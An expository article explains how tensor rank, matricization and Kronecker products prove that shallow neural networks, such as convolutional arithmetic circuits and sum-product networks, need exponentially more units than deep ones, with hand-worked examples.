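# Tensor rank and matricization as tools for proving lower bounds on neural network size

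## What a lower bound on network size is, and the algebra it needs

A neural network computes a function by passing input numbers, such as the pixels of an image, through layers of simple units that combine them into one or more output numbers. Networks of very different sizes can compute the same function. A lower bound on network size is a theorem of the form "every network of type B that computes the function f has at least N units". Such theorems make precise the idea that one design, usually a deep network with many layers, needs fewer units than another, usually a shallow network with a single hidden layer between input and output. Tensor rank and matricization are tools from linear algebra for proving these bounds.

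One example of a small network is enough to prove that a function needs only a few units. Proving that it needs many is harder, because it requires ruling out every smaller network of type B under every choice of weights. There are infinitely many of these, so instead of checking them one by one, a proof uses a single quantity that is small for all small networks of type B and large for the function.

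Sum-product networks, whose units compute either a product or a weighted sum of their inputs, provide a simple example. *Shallow vs. Deep Sum-Product Networks* (Delalleau and Bengio, 2011) compares deep and shallow versions on a family of functions that starts with x₁x₂ + x₃x₄. Larger members of the family take n inputs, where n is a power of 4, and alternate between multiplying neighbouring values in pairs and adding them in pairs. The deep network has n − 1 units. A shallow network has to multiply everything out, which gives 2^(√n − 1) different products, and each product takes a hidden unit. With 16 inputs, the deep network has 15 units and the shallow one needs 8 hidden units. With 64 inputs the figures are 63 and 128, and with 1,024 inputs they are 1,023 and more than two billion. Lower bounds describe this kind of growth and may mean little for small inputs.

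Definitions differ in how much growth they require. Cohen, Sharir and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis and Design of Convolutional Networks via Hierarchical Tensor Decompositions*, call architecture A expressively efficient with respect to B if A can replicate any function B computes with size at most linear in B's, and A also computes some functions that B can replicate only with size that grows faster than linearly in A's. The term depth efficiency is usually stricter and means that a small deep network computes a function for which a shallow network needs super-polynomial size, larger than any fixed power of the number of inputs.

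Whether B can compute the function at some size is a separate question, called universality, and the answer is usually yes. Delalleau and Bengio point out that the output of any sum-product network can be expanded into a sum of products, which is itself a shallow network. Martens and Medabalimi (2014), in *On the Expressive Efficiency of Sum Product Networks*, describe universality proofs as essentially simulating a giant look-up table. For a grey-scale image of 100 × 100 pixels, a table with just two brightness levels per pixel has 2^10,000 entries, so universality does not guarantee a network small enough to build.

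A lower bound on the size of networks that compute f exactly does not rule out a small network of type B that approximates f closely enough for practical purposes. Ruling that out requires a further argument.

Even when suitable weights exist, training may not find them, and Delalleau and Bengio explicitly set that question aside. Borsoi, Usevich and Clausel (2025), in *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks*, likewise distinguish what a network can express, whether an algorithm can learn it, and how well the trained network does on new data. A lower bound also does not show that the functions in question are worth computing. Cohen and colleagues note that the functions A computes at small size are only a small part of the space of all functions, and that part might contain nothing that a real task requires.

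### Tensors and CP rank

A tensor is a table of numbers with one or more indices. The number of indices is its order, and each index is called a mode. The vector (1, 2) has order 1, a matrix has order 2, and a 2×2×2 block of eight numbers has order 3. Here N is the order and M is the number of values each index can take, so the tensor has M^N entries. For a network with N inputs, each mode corresponds to one input.

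The tensor product, written ⊗, multiplies every entry of one tensor by every entry of another, and the order of the result is the sum of their orders. If u = (1, 2) and v = (3, 4), then u ⊗ v is the matrix with rows (3, 4) and (6, 8). Taking the product with a third vector w = (1, 10) gives the 2×2×2 tensor u ⊗ v ⊗ w, whose entry at position (2, 1, 2) is 2 × 3 × 10 = 60.

A product of N vectors of length M has M^N entries, but only N·M numbers are needed to determine them. Most tensors are not of this form, but every tensor is a sum of such products. The smallest number of products needed is the tensor's CP rank, or tensor rank. (CP abbreviates CANDECOMP/PARAFAC, an older double name for the decomposition.) For example, the 2×2×2 tensor with a 1 at positions (1, 1, 1) and (2, 2, 2) and 0 everywhere else equals e₁ ⊗ e₁ ⊗ e₁ + e₂ ⊗ e₂ ⊗ e₂, where e₁ = (1, 0) and e₂ = (0, 1), so its CP rank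 is at most 2. The rank is exactly 2 because no single product a ⊗ b ⊗ c equals this tensor. If a product is nonzero at both of those positions, then a, b and c have no zero entries, so the product is also nonzero at (1, 1, 2), where the tensor has a 0.

For matrices, CP rank is the ordinary matrix rank. For tensors of order 3 or more, it can exceed the size of every mode. A 10×10 matrix has rank at most 10, but almost all 10×10×10 complex tensors have CP rank 36, according to a formula that Borsoi and colleagues quote. Computing a CP decomposition is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known algorithm is efficient in every case, and the hand argument above does not extend to a tensor with a hundred modes. Gaussian elimination computes the rank of a matrix efficiently, which is the reason for turning the tensor into a matrix.

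### Turning a tensor into a matrix

Matricization rearranges a tensor as a matrix by sending some modes to the rows and the others to the columns. The division of the modes into these two groups is the cut. Cohen, Sharir and Shashua (2015), in *On the Expressive Power of Deep Learning*, send the odd modes to the rows and the even modes to the columns. For a 2×2×2×2 tensor A with indices d₁, d₂, d₃ and d₄, every row then stands for a pair (d₁, d₃) and every column for a pair (d₂, d₄):

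| (d₁, d₃) \ (d₂, d₄) | (1, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, 1) | (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **(1, 1)** | A₁₁₁₁ | A₁₁₁₂ | A₁₂₁₁ | A₁₂₁₂ |
| **(1, 2)** | A₁₁₂₁ | A₁₁₂₂ | A₁₂₂₁ | A₁₂₂₂ |
| **(2, 1)** | A₂₁₁₁ | A₂₁₁₂ | A₂₂₁₁ | A₂₂₁₂ |
| **(2, 2)** | A₂₁₂₁ | A₂₁₂₂ | A₂₂₂₁ | A₂₂₂₂ |

The entry A₂₁₁₂ is in the third row because d₁ = 2 and d₃ = 1, and in the second column because d₂ = 1 and d₄ = 2. In general, the row number is 1 + 2(d₁ − 1) + (d₃ − 1), and the same formula gives the column number with d₂ and d₄ in place of d₁ and d₃. Matricization changes only the layout of the sixteen numbers. Square brackets around a tensor denote its matrix form, so the matrix form of A is [A].

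The remaining operation is the Kronecker product of two matrices, with the symbol ⊙. It replaces each entry of the first matrix by that entry times the whole second matrix. Let B have rows (1, 2) and (2, 4), and let I be the 2×2 identity matrix. Then B ⊙ I is the 4×4 matrix with rows

- (1, 0, 2, 0)
- (0, 1, 0, 2)
- (2, 0, 4, 0)
- (0, 2, 0, 4)

The last two rows are twice the first two, so the rank is 2. B has rank 1 and I has rank 2, so the rank of their Kronecker product is the product of their ranks. This holds for any pair of matrices.

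Matricization turns the tensor product into the Kronecker product. For two matrices B and C, the tensor B ⊗ C has the entry B(d₁, d₂) × C(d₃, d₄) at position (d₁, d₂, d₃, d₄). The odd–even cut moves this entry to row (d₁, d₃) and column (d₂, d₄), which is its position in the Kronecker product B ⊙ C. So [B ⊗ C] = [B] ⊙ [C], and the identity holds for all tensors of even order.

A tensor's CP rank is at least the rank of its matricization. Matricization turns a product of N vectors (N even) into a Kronecker product of N/2 matrices, each of rank at most 1. Ranks multiply under the Kronecker product, so the result also has rank at most 1, and a sum of Z such products has rank at most Z. We can therefore show that a tensor needs at least R products by finding a matricization of rank R.

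For example, the matricization of the tensor I ⊗ I is I ⊙ I, the 4×4 identity matrix, which has rank 4, so the tensor's CP rank is at least 4. Writing each I as e₁ ⊗ e₁ + e₂ ⊗ e₂ and multiplying out gives a sum of four products, so the CP rank is exactly 4. The bound depends on the cut, however. With modes 1 and 2 as rows and modes 3 and 4 as columns, the same sixteen numbers form a matrix of rank 1, which shows only that the CP rank is at least 1.

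### From rank to network size

To prove a lower bound, we fix a cut and show that every network of type B with Z units gives a matrix of rank at most Z, or at most some other slowly growing function of Z, whatever its weights. We then show that the function computed by the small network A gives a matrix of rank at least R. If a network of type B computes the same function, it gives the same matrix, so Z must be at least R. The upper bound on rank typically relies on the fact that the rank of a sum is at most the sum of the ranks. The lower bound on rank typically relies on the Kronecker product, which multiplies ranks and can make them very large within a few layers.

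Martens and Medabalimi give what is probably the shortest complete example. Their function EQUAL takes n bits and outputs 1 if the first half of the input equals the second half, and 0 otherwise. Its outputs form a matrix with one row for each possible first half and one column for each possible second half. An entry is 1 only where the two halves agree, so this is an identity matrix with 2^(n/2) rows, and its rank is 2^(n/2). The bound applies to sum-product networks of depth 3, counting the inputs as a layer, in which no two terms of a product depend on the same input and all the terms of a sum depend on the same inputs. Martens and Medabalimi prove that the middle layer of such a network computing EQUAL has at least as many nodes as the rank of this matrix, which is 1,048,576 for n = 40.

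A network with one more layer avoids this difficulty. For bits x and y, the expression xy + (1 − x)(1 − y) is 1 when they agree and 0 when they do not. Multiplying these expressions for all n/2 pairs of corresponding bits gives EQUAL. For n = 40, the network needs two product nodes and one sum node for each of the twenty pairs, plus one product node at the top, which makes 61 nodes above the inputs.

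The shallow network in this example must be large even if its output is only approximately right. A sum-product network of this kind defines a probability distribution over its inputs, with each input's probability proportional to the network's output on that input. Suppose the shallow network only has to give all matching inputs the same probability to within a factor of 2, and may put up to a quarter of the total probability on inputs that do not match. Martens and Medabalimi show that it still needs at least 2^(n/2 − 2)/3 nodes in the middle layer, or 87,382 for n = 40. This is because an identity matrix keeps much of its rank under modest changes. If the changes to a k×k identity matrix add up to Δ in absolute value, the rank is still at least (k − Δ)/2.

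But EQUAL is a single, hand-picked function. We need the notion of measure zero to ask how common such functions are among those that a deep network computes. A set has measure zero if it takes up no volume in the space around it, as a line segment takes up no area in the plane. A point drawn at random from a continuous distribution then falls in the set with probability 0. The 2×2 matrices of rank below 2 have measure zero in the four-dimensional space of 2×2 matrices, because they must satisfy a₁₁a₂₂ = a₁₂a₂₁. A property that holds outside a set of measure zero holds "almost everywhere", or "generically". Depth efficiency is complete when it holds for all weight settings of the deep network except a set of measure zero.

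### Where the method came from

Most of these tools predate deep learning and come from circuit complexity, which studies how many elementary operations a computation takes. In *Lower Bounds on Arithmetic Circuits via Partial Derivatives*, Nisan and Wigderson (1995) measured the complexity of a polynomial by taking all its partial derivatives and counting how many are linearly independent. This count is at most 2 for a linear function, at most the sum of the individual counts for a sum of polynomials, and at most their product for a product. A circuit that adds s products of at most k linear functions each therefore computes a polynomial with a count of at most s·2^k.

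Nisan and Wigderson applied this to the elementary symmetric polynomials, each of which is the sum of all products of a fixed number of distinct variables. For degree 10 in 100 variables, the count is at least 75,287,520, the number of ways to choose 5 variables out of 100. In a homogeneous circuit, where every node computes a polynomial whose terms all have the same degree, products of more than 10 factors don't help here, so s is at least 75,287,520 / 2^10, or about 73,500. Ben-Or and others had observed that without the homogeneity condition, circuits of the same depth can compute every elementary symmetric polynomial in polynomial size. A lower bound applies to the type of network named in the theorem, and it can fail when a seemingly technical condition on that type is relaxed.

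Derivatives and matricization are closely linked. Suppose that every term of a polynomial contains exactly one variable from each of several groups. Its coefficients can be arranged in a matrix with a row for each choice of variables from half the groups and a column for each choice from the other half. Differentiating with respect to the variables of one row gives the polynomial whose coefficients are in that row, so the number of linearly independent derivatives is the rank of the matrix. For the product of a chain of matrices, Nisan and Wigderson differentiated with respect to the entries of the even-numbered matrices, which is equivalent to using the odd–even cut. Raz and Yehudayoff, in *Lower Bounds and Separations for Constant Depth Multilinear Circuits* (2009), proved that for every constant d, some polynomial has a polynomial-size multilinear circuit with d + 1 levels of multiplication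 but needs a multilinear circuit of super-polynomial size with d levels. In a multilinear circuit, every gate computes a polynomial in which no variable has a power above 1. The matrix that Martens and Medabalimi used for EQUAL comes instead from communication complexity, which studies how much two parties must tell each other when each holds half of an input.

In 2011, Delalleau and Bengio proved a lower bound on the size of sum-product networks by counting products directly, without any matrix. Their result separated only the shallowest networks from deeper ones. Martens and Medabalimi used rank instead of counting. They also adapted the theorem of Raz and Yehudayoff to show that each additional level of multiplication, up to any constant depth, lets networks of polynomial size compute more functions.

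Numerical analysts had meanwhile found a similar contrast. In 2009 Hackbusch and Kühn introduced the hierarchical Tucker (HT) decomposition, which stores huge tensors by building them up a binary tree, alternating tensor products and weighted sums. To motivate it, they gave one specific tensor that HT stores compactly but that needs exponentially many terms in a CP decomposition.

Cohen and colleagues combined the two lines of work in 2015 to address two shortcomings of earlier results. The networks in those results did not resemble the convolutional networks then used for images, which apply the same small filters at every position and then pool neighbouring values. The theorems also proved only that some separating functions exist, so shallow networks might still suffice for nearly everything else a deep network computes. Cohen and colleagues instead studied a convolutional network that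 pools by multiplication. Its shallow version corresponds to a CP decomposition and its deep version to an HT decomposition, and for almost all weights of the deep version, the shallow one needs exponentially many channels. The proof took matricization from circuit complexity and the "almost all" from work on tensors, where measure-zero arguments were routine. Such arguments were much less common in circuit complexity, partly because it is often unclear what space to measure for a general circuit. For a network with adjustable weights, the obvious choice is the space of its weights.

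## Writing a network's function as a tensor

A proof based on tensor rank starts by writing the network's function as a tensor. This is easiest for the convolutional arithmetic circuit, which Cohen and colleagues studied in 2015. After its first layer, this network uses only weighted sums and products, so its output is a polynomial in the first layer's outputs. The coefficients of this polynomial form the tensor.

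### The convolutional arithmetic circuit

The input consists of N patches, each a vector of s numbers. In an image, a patch is a small square of pixels. *Convolutional Rectifier Networks as Generalized Tensor Decompositions* (Cohen and Shashua, 2016) gives the example of a 32×32 colour image with a 5×5 patch around every pixel. N is then 1,024, the number of pixels, and s is 75, because each patch has 25 pixels with three colour values each.

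The first layer applies the same M representation functions to each of the N patches. Each function turns a patch into one number. It might be an ordinary neuron, which applies a nonlinear function to a weighted sum of the patch's numbers, or a Gaussian, which is largest for patches close to a particular pattern. The later layers receive only the resulting N·M numbers.

Each hidden layer then has two steps. The first is a 1×1 convolution, which computes several weighted sums, called channels, of the values at each location. "1×1" means that no sum mixes values from different locations. The second step is product pooling, which multiplies the values at neighbouring locations, separately for each channel. Unlike most convolutional networks, this one has no nonlinear activation between the two steps. The last hidden layer leaves a single location, and each output of the network is a weighted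 sum of the values there. A network that sorts images into categories has one output per category and picks the category with the highest output. The outputs differ only in the weights of the final sum, so analysing one of them is enough.

The product of a thousand numbers can easily be too large or too small for a computer to store. Cohen and colleagues suggest working with logarithms, which turn products into sums. This gives an architecture called SimNets. They report that it matched leading convolutional networks of the time on several image benchmarks and did better when computing power was limited. However, the logarithms require every value in the network to be nonnegative, and some tensors need a larger decomposition under that restriction.

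### The coefficient tensor

Suppose that each patch is a single number x and that there are two representation functions, the constant 1 and x itself. With N = 4, choosing one function for each patch and multiplying the results gives sixteen possible products, from 1 to x₁x₂x₃x₄. The circuit's output is always a weighted sum of these sixteen. One function it can compute is

(1 + x₁x₂)(1 + x₃x₄) = 1 + x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄.

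In general, let f(d, x) be the value of representation function d on patch x. For N = 4 the output has the form

h(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) = Σ A(d₁, d₂, d₃, d₄) · f(d₁, x₁) · f(d₂, x₂) · f(d₃, x₃) · f(d₄, x₄),

where each index runs from 1 to M. The numbers A(d₁, d₂, d₃, d₄) form the coefficient tensor, which has one mode per patch and M^N entries in all. For N = 16 and M = 10, that is 10^16 entries. In the example above, index 1 stands for the constant and index 2 for x, so the tensor has a 1 wherever d₁ = d₂ and d₃ = d₄, and a 0 everywhere else. This is the tensor I ⊗ I, which has CP rank 4.

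The coefficient tensor is unique if the representation functions are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Their products are then linearly independent too, so different coefficient tensors give different functions. Without this condition, a function with a high-rank coefficient tensor might also have a low-rank one, and a bound based on the high-rank tensor would be wrong.

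Two rules connect the layers of the circuit to operations on tensors:

- A weighted sum of functions has the same weighted sum of their coefficient tensors.
- A product of two functions that depend on different patches has the tensor product of their coefficient tensors.

The second rule follows from multiplying out the two functions. If one contains the term 3x₁ and the other contains 5x₃, their product contains 15x₁x₃, and 15 is the matching entry of the tensor product. The functions have to depend on different patches because two functions of x₁ could give x₁², which is not one of the sixteen products. In the circuit, pooling windows don't overlap, so pooling always multiplies functions of different patches. *On the Expressive Power of Overlapping Architectures of Deep Learning* (2017) covers networks with overlapping windows, which need a different formulation.

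### One hidden layer gives a CP decomposition

The shallow circuit has one hidden layer with Z channels, and its pooling multiplies all N locations at once. In channel z, the convolution takes a weighted sum of the M values at location i. Call the vector of its weights v(i, z). By the second rule, pooling gives a function with coefficient tensor v(1, z) ⊗ … ⊗ v(N, z). The output adds up the channels with weights w(z), so by the first rule

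A = Σ w(z) · v(1, z) ⊗ v(2, z) ⊗ … ⊗ v(N, z), summed over z = 1, …, Z.

This is a CP decomposition with Z terms. Conversely, any such decomposition gives the weights of a shallow circuit. So if the representation functions are fixed and linearly independent, the smallest number of channels that can compute a function is the CP rank of its coefficient tensor. For example, (1 + x₁x₂)(1 + x₃x₄) needs four channels, while x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ needs two, one for each term.

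*Supervised Learning for Non-Sequential Data* (2020) uses the same model outside image recognition. Its predictor, based on the CP decomposition, is a shallow circuit in which each patch is a single number.

M^(N−1) channels are enough for the shallow circuit to produce any coefficient tensor, because one tensor product can reproduce a line of M entries along one mode and be zero everywhere else. For N = 16 and M = 10, that is 10^15 channels.

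### A deep network gives an HT decomposition

The deep circuit pools over pairs of locations, so each hidden layer halves the number of locations, and L = log₂ N layers reduce it to one. For N = 4, the circuit has two hidden layers. Suppose each has r channels, and let v(j, α) be the first layer's weight vector for location j and channel α.

1. The first convolution gives a function of patch j with coefficient vector v(j, α). Pooling multiplies patch 1 with patch 2 and patch 3 with patch 4, which gives v(1, α) ⊗ v(2, α) and v(3, α) ⊗ v(4, α).
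2. The second convolution takes weighted sums over the channels at each of the two remaining locations. The coefficients are now M×M matrices, P(γ) for the left location and Q(γ) for the right:
   - P(γ) = Σ b(γ, α) · v(1, α) ⊗ v(2, α), summed over α = 1, …, r
   - Q(γ) = Σ c(γ, α) · v(3, α) ⊗ v(4, α), summed over α = 1, …, r
3. Pooling multiplies the two locations, and the output adds up the channels:
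   - A = Σ w(γ) · P(γ) ⊗ Q(γ), summed over γ = 1, …, r

This is a hierarchical Tucker decomposition. For larger N, the pattern in step 2 repeats. With N = 16, the layers build tensors of order 2, then 4, then 8, and the output has order 16.

A deep circuit can compute (1 + x₁x₂)(1 + x₃x₄) with two first-layer channels at every location, one equal to 1 and the other to x. Adding the two channels after the first pooling gives 1 + x₁x₂ on the left and 1 + x₃x₄ on the right, and the second pooling multiplies these sums. Because the circuit adds before the last multiplication, two channels in the first layer and one in the second are enough, compared with four in the shallow circuit.

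The decomposition is a special case of the one Hackbusch and Kühn introduced. In their version, the product in step 3 may combine P(γ) with Q(δ) for any two channels γ and δ, but pooling multiplies only values in the same channel. *Tensor Networks for Dimensionality Reduction and Large-Scale Optimizations* (2017) describes the circuit as a simplified HT network. Cohen and colleagues chose the simpler form because it resembles ordinary convolutional networks, and they note that their theorems extend easily to the general version.

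Pairing neighbours is only one way to arrange the multiplications. Any tree that merges the inputs step by step gives a decomposition, and *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) describes each merge as a small tensor factorization. Cohen and colleagues point out in their 2017 overview that networks and decompositions correspond one-to-one, so changing the number of layers or the pooling windows also changes the decomposition.

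### The sizes of the two networks

For N = 16, M = 10 and r = 10 channels in every hidden layer, the deep circuit has these weights:

| Part of the network | Locations × channels × inputs per channel | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 16 × 10 × 10 | 1,600 |
| Second convolution | 8 × 10 × 10 | 800 |
| Third convolution | 4 × 10 × 10 | 400 |
| Fourth convolution | 2 × 10 × 10 | 200 |
| Output | 10 | 10 |
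| **Total** | | **3,010** |

These 3,010 numbers determine all 10^16 entries of the coefficient tensor. The count excludes any weights inside the representation functions, which the shallow circuit also has.

The deep circuit can also imitate any shallow circuit with Z channels if it has r = Z channels per layer. Every convolution after the first simply passes each channel on unchanged. For N = 4, this means b(γ, α) = c(γ, α) = 1 when α = γ and 0 otherwise. Then P(γ) = v(1, γ) ⊗ v(2, γ) and Q(γ) = v(3, γ) ⊗ v(4, γ), and the formula for A becomes

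A = Σ w(γ) · v(1, γ) ⊗ v(2, γ) ⊗ v(3, γ) ⊗ v(4, γ),

which is the shallow circuit's CP decomposition.

This increases the number of weights only polynomially. The shallow circuit has N·M·Z + Z weights, and the deep one adds (N − 2)·Z². With Z = 10 in the example, the number of weights rises from 1,610 to 3,010. With Z = 1,000 it rises from 161,000 to about 14.2 million, which is a large increase but tiny compared with the exponential growth that can occur when a shallow circuit has to reproduce a deep one. A deep circuit therefore never needs many more weights than this to reproduce a shallow one. The remaining task is to show how many weights depth can save.

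### The grid tensor

Many functions, including those computed by networks with max pooling, have no coefficient tensor. For example, with the representation functions 1 and x, a circuit with two inputs computes functions of the form a + bx₁ + cx₂ + dx₁x₂, and no choice of a, b, c and d gives max(x₁, x₂) for all inputs.

Cohen and Shashua therefore use the function's values instead of its coefficients. They fix M sample patches, called templates, and feed the network every sequence of N templates. Entry (d₁, …, d_N) of the grid tensor is the network's output on the sequence of templates numbered d₁, …, d_N. With the templates 0 and 1, the grid tensor of max(x₁, x₂) is the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 1). The grid tensor exists for any function and, like the coefficient tensor, has M^N entries.

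For a convolutional arithmetic circuit, the formulas for the two tensors differ only in their first-layer vectors. Let F be the M×M matrix whose entry in row c and column d is the value of representation function d on template c. A weighted sum of representation functions with weight vector v takes the values F·v on the templates, so we get the grid tensor by replacing every first-layer vector v in the formulas above with F·v. The shallow circuit's grid tensor is therefore still a sum of Z tensor products, and the deep circuit's still has an HT decomposition.

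If F is invertible, every matricization of the grid tensor has the same rank as the corresponding matricization of the coefficient tensor, because multiplying the coefficient matricization on each side by an invertible matrix gives the grid matricization. One of these matrices is a Kronecker product of copies of F, and the other is a Kronecker product of copies of its transpose. For example, the function 1 + x₁x₂ has the 2×2 identity as its coefficient matrix. On the templates 0 and 1, its grid tensor has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2). Both matrices have rank 2.

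If F is not invertible, the grid tensor can have lower rank than the coefficient tensor. For example, if the representation functions are 1 and x² and the templates are −1 and 1, all four entries of F are 1. The function 1 + x₁²x₂² again has the identity as its coefficient matrix, which has rank 2, but it equals 2 at every point of the grid, so its grid tensor has rank 1. Changing the templates to 0 and 1 raises the grid tensor's rank to 2.

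Cohen and Shashua prove that suitable templates always exist when the representation functions are continuous and linearly independent. They also prove a converse for neurons with the ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with 0. Given any M distinct templates, there are M such neurons that make F invertible. The proof picks a direction along which the templates have M different positions, and gives each neuron a threshold so that the first is active on all M templates, the second on all but the lowest, and so on. F is then a triangular matrix with no zeros on its diagonal.

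Only the deep network needs an invertible F. The shallow network's grid tensor is a sum of Z products for any choice of its own F, so its matricizations have rank at most Z. The bound on its size therefore holds whatever representation functions it uses, even if they differ from the deep network's. But comparing the coefficient tensors directly requires both networks to use the same functions.

### What covering templates assume

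Different functions can have the same grid tensor. The polynomial x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ agrees with max(x₁, x₂) whenever both inputs are 0 or 1, but at x₁ = x₂ = ½ the polynomial is ¾ and the maximum is ½. Templates are "covering" if the function's values away from the grid don't matter for the classification task. If every input is a black or white pixel with value 0 or 1, the two templates 0 and 1 are covering. If every input is a single grey-scale pixel with the usual 256 brightness levels, 256 templates are enough.

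The assumption is harder to justify for larger patches. Cohen and Shashua cite studies in which a mixture of 64 Gaussian distributions described image patches of up to 16×16 pixels well, and conclude that around 100 templates should be enough. But the more detailed argument by Cohen and colleagues also assumes that each Gaussian is narrow and that the correct output barely changes within it. A good fit with 64 Gaussians does not establish either assumption, because Gaussians in the mixture may be wide. Cohen and colleagues call the condition restrictive and their analysis approximate.

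Lower bounds do not need covering templates. Two networks that compute the same function agree on every grid, so a difference on one grid proves that their functions differ. The covering assumption matters for results showing that a network can compute a given function, because agreement on the grid must then imply agreement on all relevant inputs.

### Choosing between the two tensors

Coefficients are better when the network's function is a polynomial in the representation values, as in the convolutional arithmetic circuit, because the coefficient tensor describes the function on all inputs and there are no templates to choose. Grids are better when the network contains operations other than sums and products, or when the two networks have different first layers.

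Recurrent networks read their inputs one at a time, and those that combine each new input with earlier ones by multiplication have a coefficient tensor in tensor-train form. *Generalized Tensor Models for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Khrulkov, Hrinchuk and Oseledets, 2019) replaces multiplication with ReLU-type operations. The resulting networks need not have a coefficient tensor, so the paper compares their grid tensors instead. These can still be built layer by layer, with the new operation replacing multiplication in the tensor product.

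### Weight sharing

So far, every location has had its own weights. An ordinary convolution uses the same weights at every location. This weight sharing limits what the circuits can represent.

In the shallow circuit, sharing makes v(1, z), …, v(N, z) equal to a single vector v(z), so

A = Σ w(z) · v(z) ⊗ v(z) ⊗ … ⊗ v(z).

This tensor is symmetric, meaning that reordering an entry's indices doesn't change its value. Shuffling the patches therefore doesn't change the network's output. The network cannot compute even x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, however many channels it has, because swapping x₂ and x₃ turns this function into x₁x₃ + x₂x₄.

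The deep circuit keeps more information about position. For N = 4, sharing makes Q(γ) equal to P(γ), and A becomes a weighted sum of terms P(γ) ⊗ P(γ). The deep circuit can still compute x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, since

x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ = ½(1 + x₁x₂)(1 + x₃x₄) − ½(1 − x₁x₂)(1 − x₃x₄),

and each product on the right applies the same function to both pairs of inputs.

Sharing still limits what the deep circuit can compute. Cohen and Shashua note that swapping the first half of the patches with the second half never changes the output. The same is true of swapping the two halves of any smaller block that the network pools. For N = 4, sharing therefore forces the output to be the same for 8 of the 24 possible orderings of the patches in the deep circuit, and for all 24 in the shallow one. For N = 16, the output must be the same for 32,768 orderings in the deep circuit and about 21 trillion in the shallow one.

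Neither circuit is universal with shared weights. If the shallow network had to share its weights, it would often be unable to compute the deep network's function at any size, so comparing the two would not show how size depends on depth. Cohen and Shashua therefore let the shallow network use separate weights at each location, even when the deep network has to share its weights.

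## Proving the bound for a deep and a shallow product network

Suppose the shallow and the deep circuit have the same N patches and the same M linearly independent representation functions. If they compute the same function, they have the same coefficient tensor A, and so the same matrix [A] under the odd–even cut. The rank of this matrix is at most Z for a shallow circuit with Z channels, but it can grow exponentially with N for the deep circuit.

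### The shallow circuit has rank at most Z

Each channel of the shallow circuit contributes one tensor product of N vectors, whose matricization has rank at most 1. This is because each entry of the matrix is the product of a factor that depends only on the row and a factor that depends only on the column, so all rows are multiples of one row.

For example, let N = 4 and take the vectors (1, 2), (1, 3), (1, −1) and (2, 1). The products of entries from vectors 1 and 3 are 1, −1, 2 and −2, which are the row factors. The products from vectors 2 and 4 are 2, 1, 6 and 3, which are the column factors. The matrix has the rows

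- (2, 1, 6, 3)
- (−2, −1, −6, −3)
- (4, 2, 12, 6)
- (−4, −2, −12, −6)

The shallow circuit sums Z such products, and the rank of a sum is at most the sum of the ranks, so [A] has rank at most Z for any weights. Each product's entries split into a row factor and a column factor however we divide the modes, so the same bound holds for any cut, as Cohen and colleagues note in their 2017 overview. We can therefore choose the cut that gives the deep circuit the highest rank.

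The same lemma appears in current work on other networks. *CP-MLPs* (2026) studies multilayer perceptron blocks in which each channel contributes one tensor product. A block with m channels gives a sum of m products, so every matricization has rank at most m. *The Multiscale Single-Index Model* (Bruna, 2026) applies the idea to a deep network with nonlinear activations and random Gaussian inputs. It gets the coefficient tensors by expanding the network's function in Hermite polynomials, which suit Gaussian inputs. Under certain conditions on the activation, the matricizations of these tensors are too far from low rank for a small shallow network to approximate the function.

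### Why ranks multiply

The deep circuit's rank grows because matricization turns tensor products into Kronecker products, and the rank of a Kronecker product B ⊙ C is the rank of B times the rank of C. The proof that the ranks multiply uses the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix B as U₁S₁V₁ᵀ, where ᵀ denotes the transpose. The matrices U₁ and V₁ are orthogonal, meaning that U₁ᵀU₁ and V₁ᵀV₁ are identity matrices. S₁ is zero except on its diagonal, which contains nonnegative numbers called singular values. Since U₁ and V₁ᵀ are invertible, multiplying by them doesn't change the rank, so the rank of B equals the rank of S₁, which is the number of nonzero singular values.

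We also need two rules, which Higham (2020), in *What is the Kronecker Product?*, lists as key properties of the operation:

- (B ⊙ C)ᵀ = Bᵀ ⊙ Cᵀ
- (B ⊙ C)(D ⊙ E) = (BD) ⊙ (CE), whenever the products BD and CE exist

We can check the rule for products block by block. The (i, j) block on the left is the sum over k of (b_ik·C)(d_kj·E). The matrix CE appears in every term, so factoring it out leaves the (i, j) entry of BD times CE, which is the (i, j) block on the right.

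Now write B = U₁S₁V₁ᵀ and C = U₂S₂V₂ᵀ. The two rules give

B ⊙ C = (U₁ ⊙ U₂)(S₁ ⊙ S₂)(V₁ ⊙ V₂)ᵀ.

The matrix U₁ ⊙ U₂ is orthogonal, because (U₁ ⊙ U₂)ᵀ(U₁ ⊙ U₂) = (U₁ᵀU₁) ⊙ (U₂ᵀU₂), which is a Kronecker product of identity matrices and therefore an identity matrix. V₁ ⊙ V₂ is orthogonal for the same reason, so B ⊙ C has the same rank as S₁ ⊙ S₂. The nonzero entries of S₁ ⊙ S₂ are the products of a nonzero singular value of B with a nonzero singular value of C, and no two of them share a row or a column. If B has rank p and C has rank q, there are p·q such entries, so B ⊙ C has rank p·q.

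For example, the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) has singular values 5 and 0, and the 2×2 identity has 1 and 1. Their Kronecker product has singular values 5, 5, 0 and 0, so its rank is 2.

For square invertible matrices, the result also follows from a formula that Johann Georg Zehfuss published in 1858. If B is m×m and C is n×n, the determinant of their Kronecker product B ⊙ C is det(B)^n·det(C)^m. This is nonzero when both determinants are nonzero, so B ⊙ C is invertible when B and C are.

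### Explicit weights for four and eight inputs

Let N = 4 and M = r = 2. At every location, give channel 1 of the first convolution the weight vector e₁ = (1, 0) and channel 2 the vector e₂ = (0, 1). The rest of the calculation follows the layers of the circuit:

1. The first pooling multiplies neighbouring locations. Both pairs of patches now have the tensor e₁ ⊗ e₁ in channel 1 and e₂ ⊗ e₂ in channel 2. As matrices, these have rank 1.
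2. The second convolution adds the two channels with weights 1 and 1 and stores the result in its own channel 1. This gives e₁ ⊗ e₁ + e₂ ⊗ e₂, the 2×2 identity matrix I, for each pair. Channel 2 is not needed, so its weights are 0.
3. The second pooling multiplies the two pairs, which gives I ⊗ I. The output takes channel 1 with weight 1.

With the representation functions 1 and x, this is the earlier example (1 + x₁x₂)(1 + x₃x₄). Its matrix [A] is the 4×4 identity, so the shallow circuit needs four channels.

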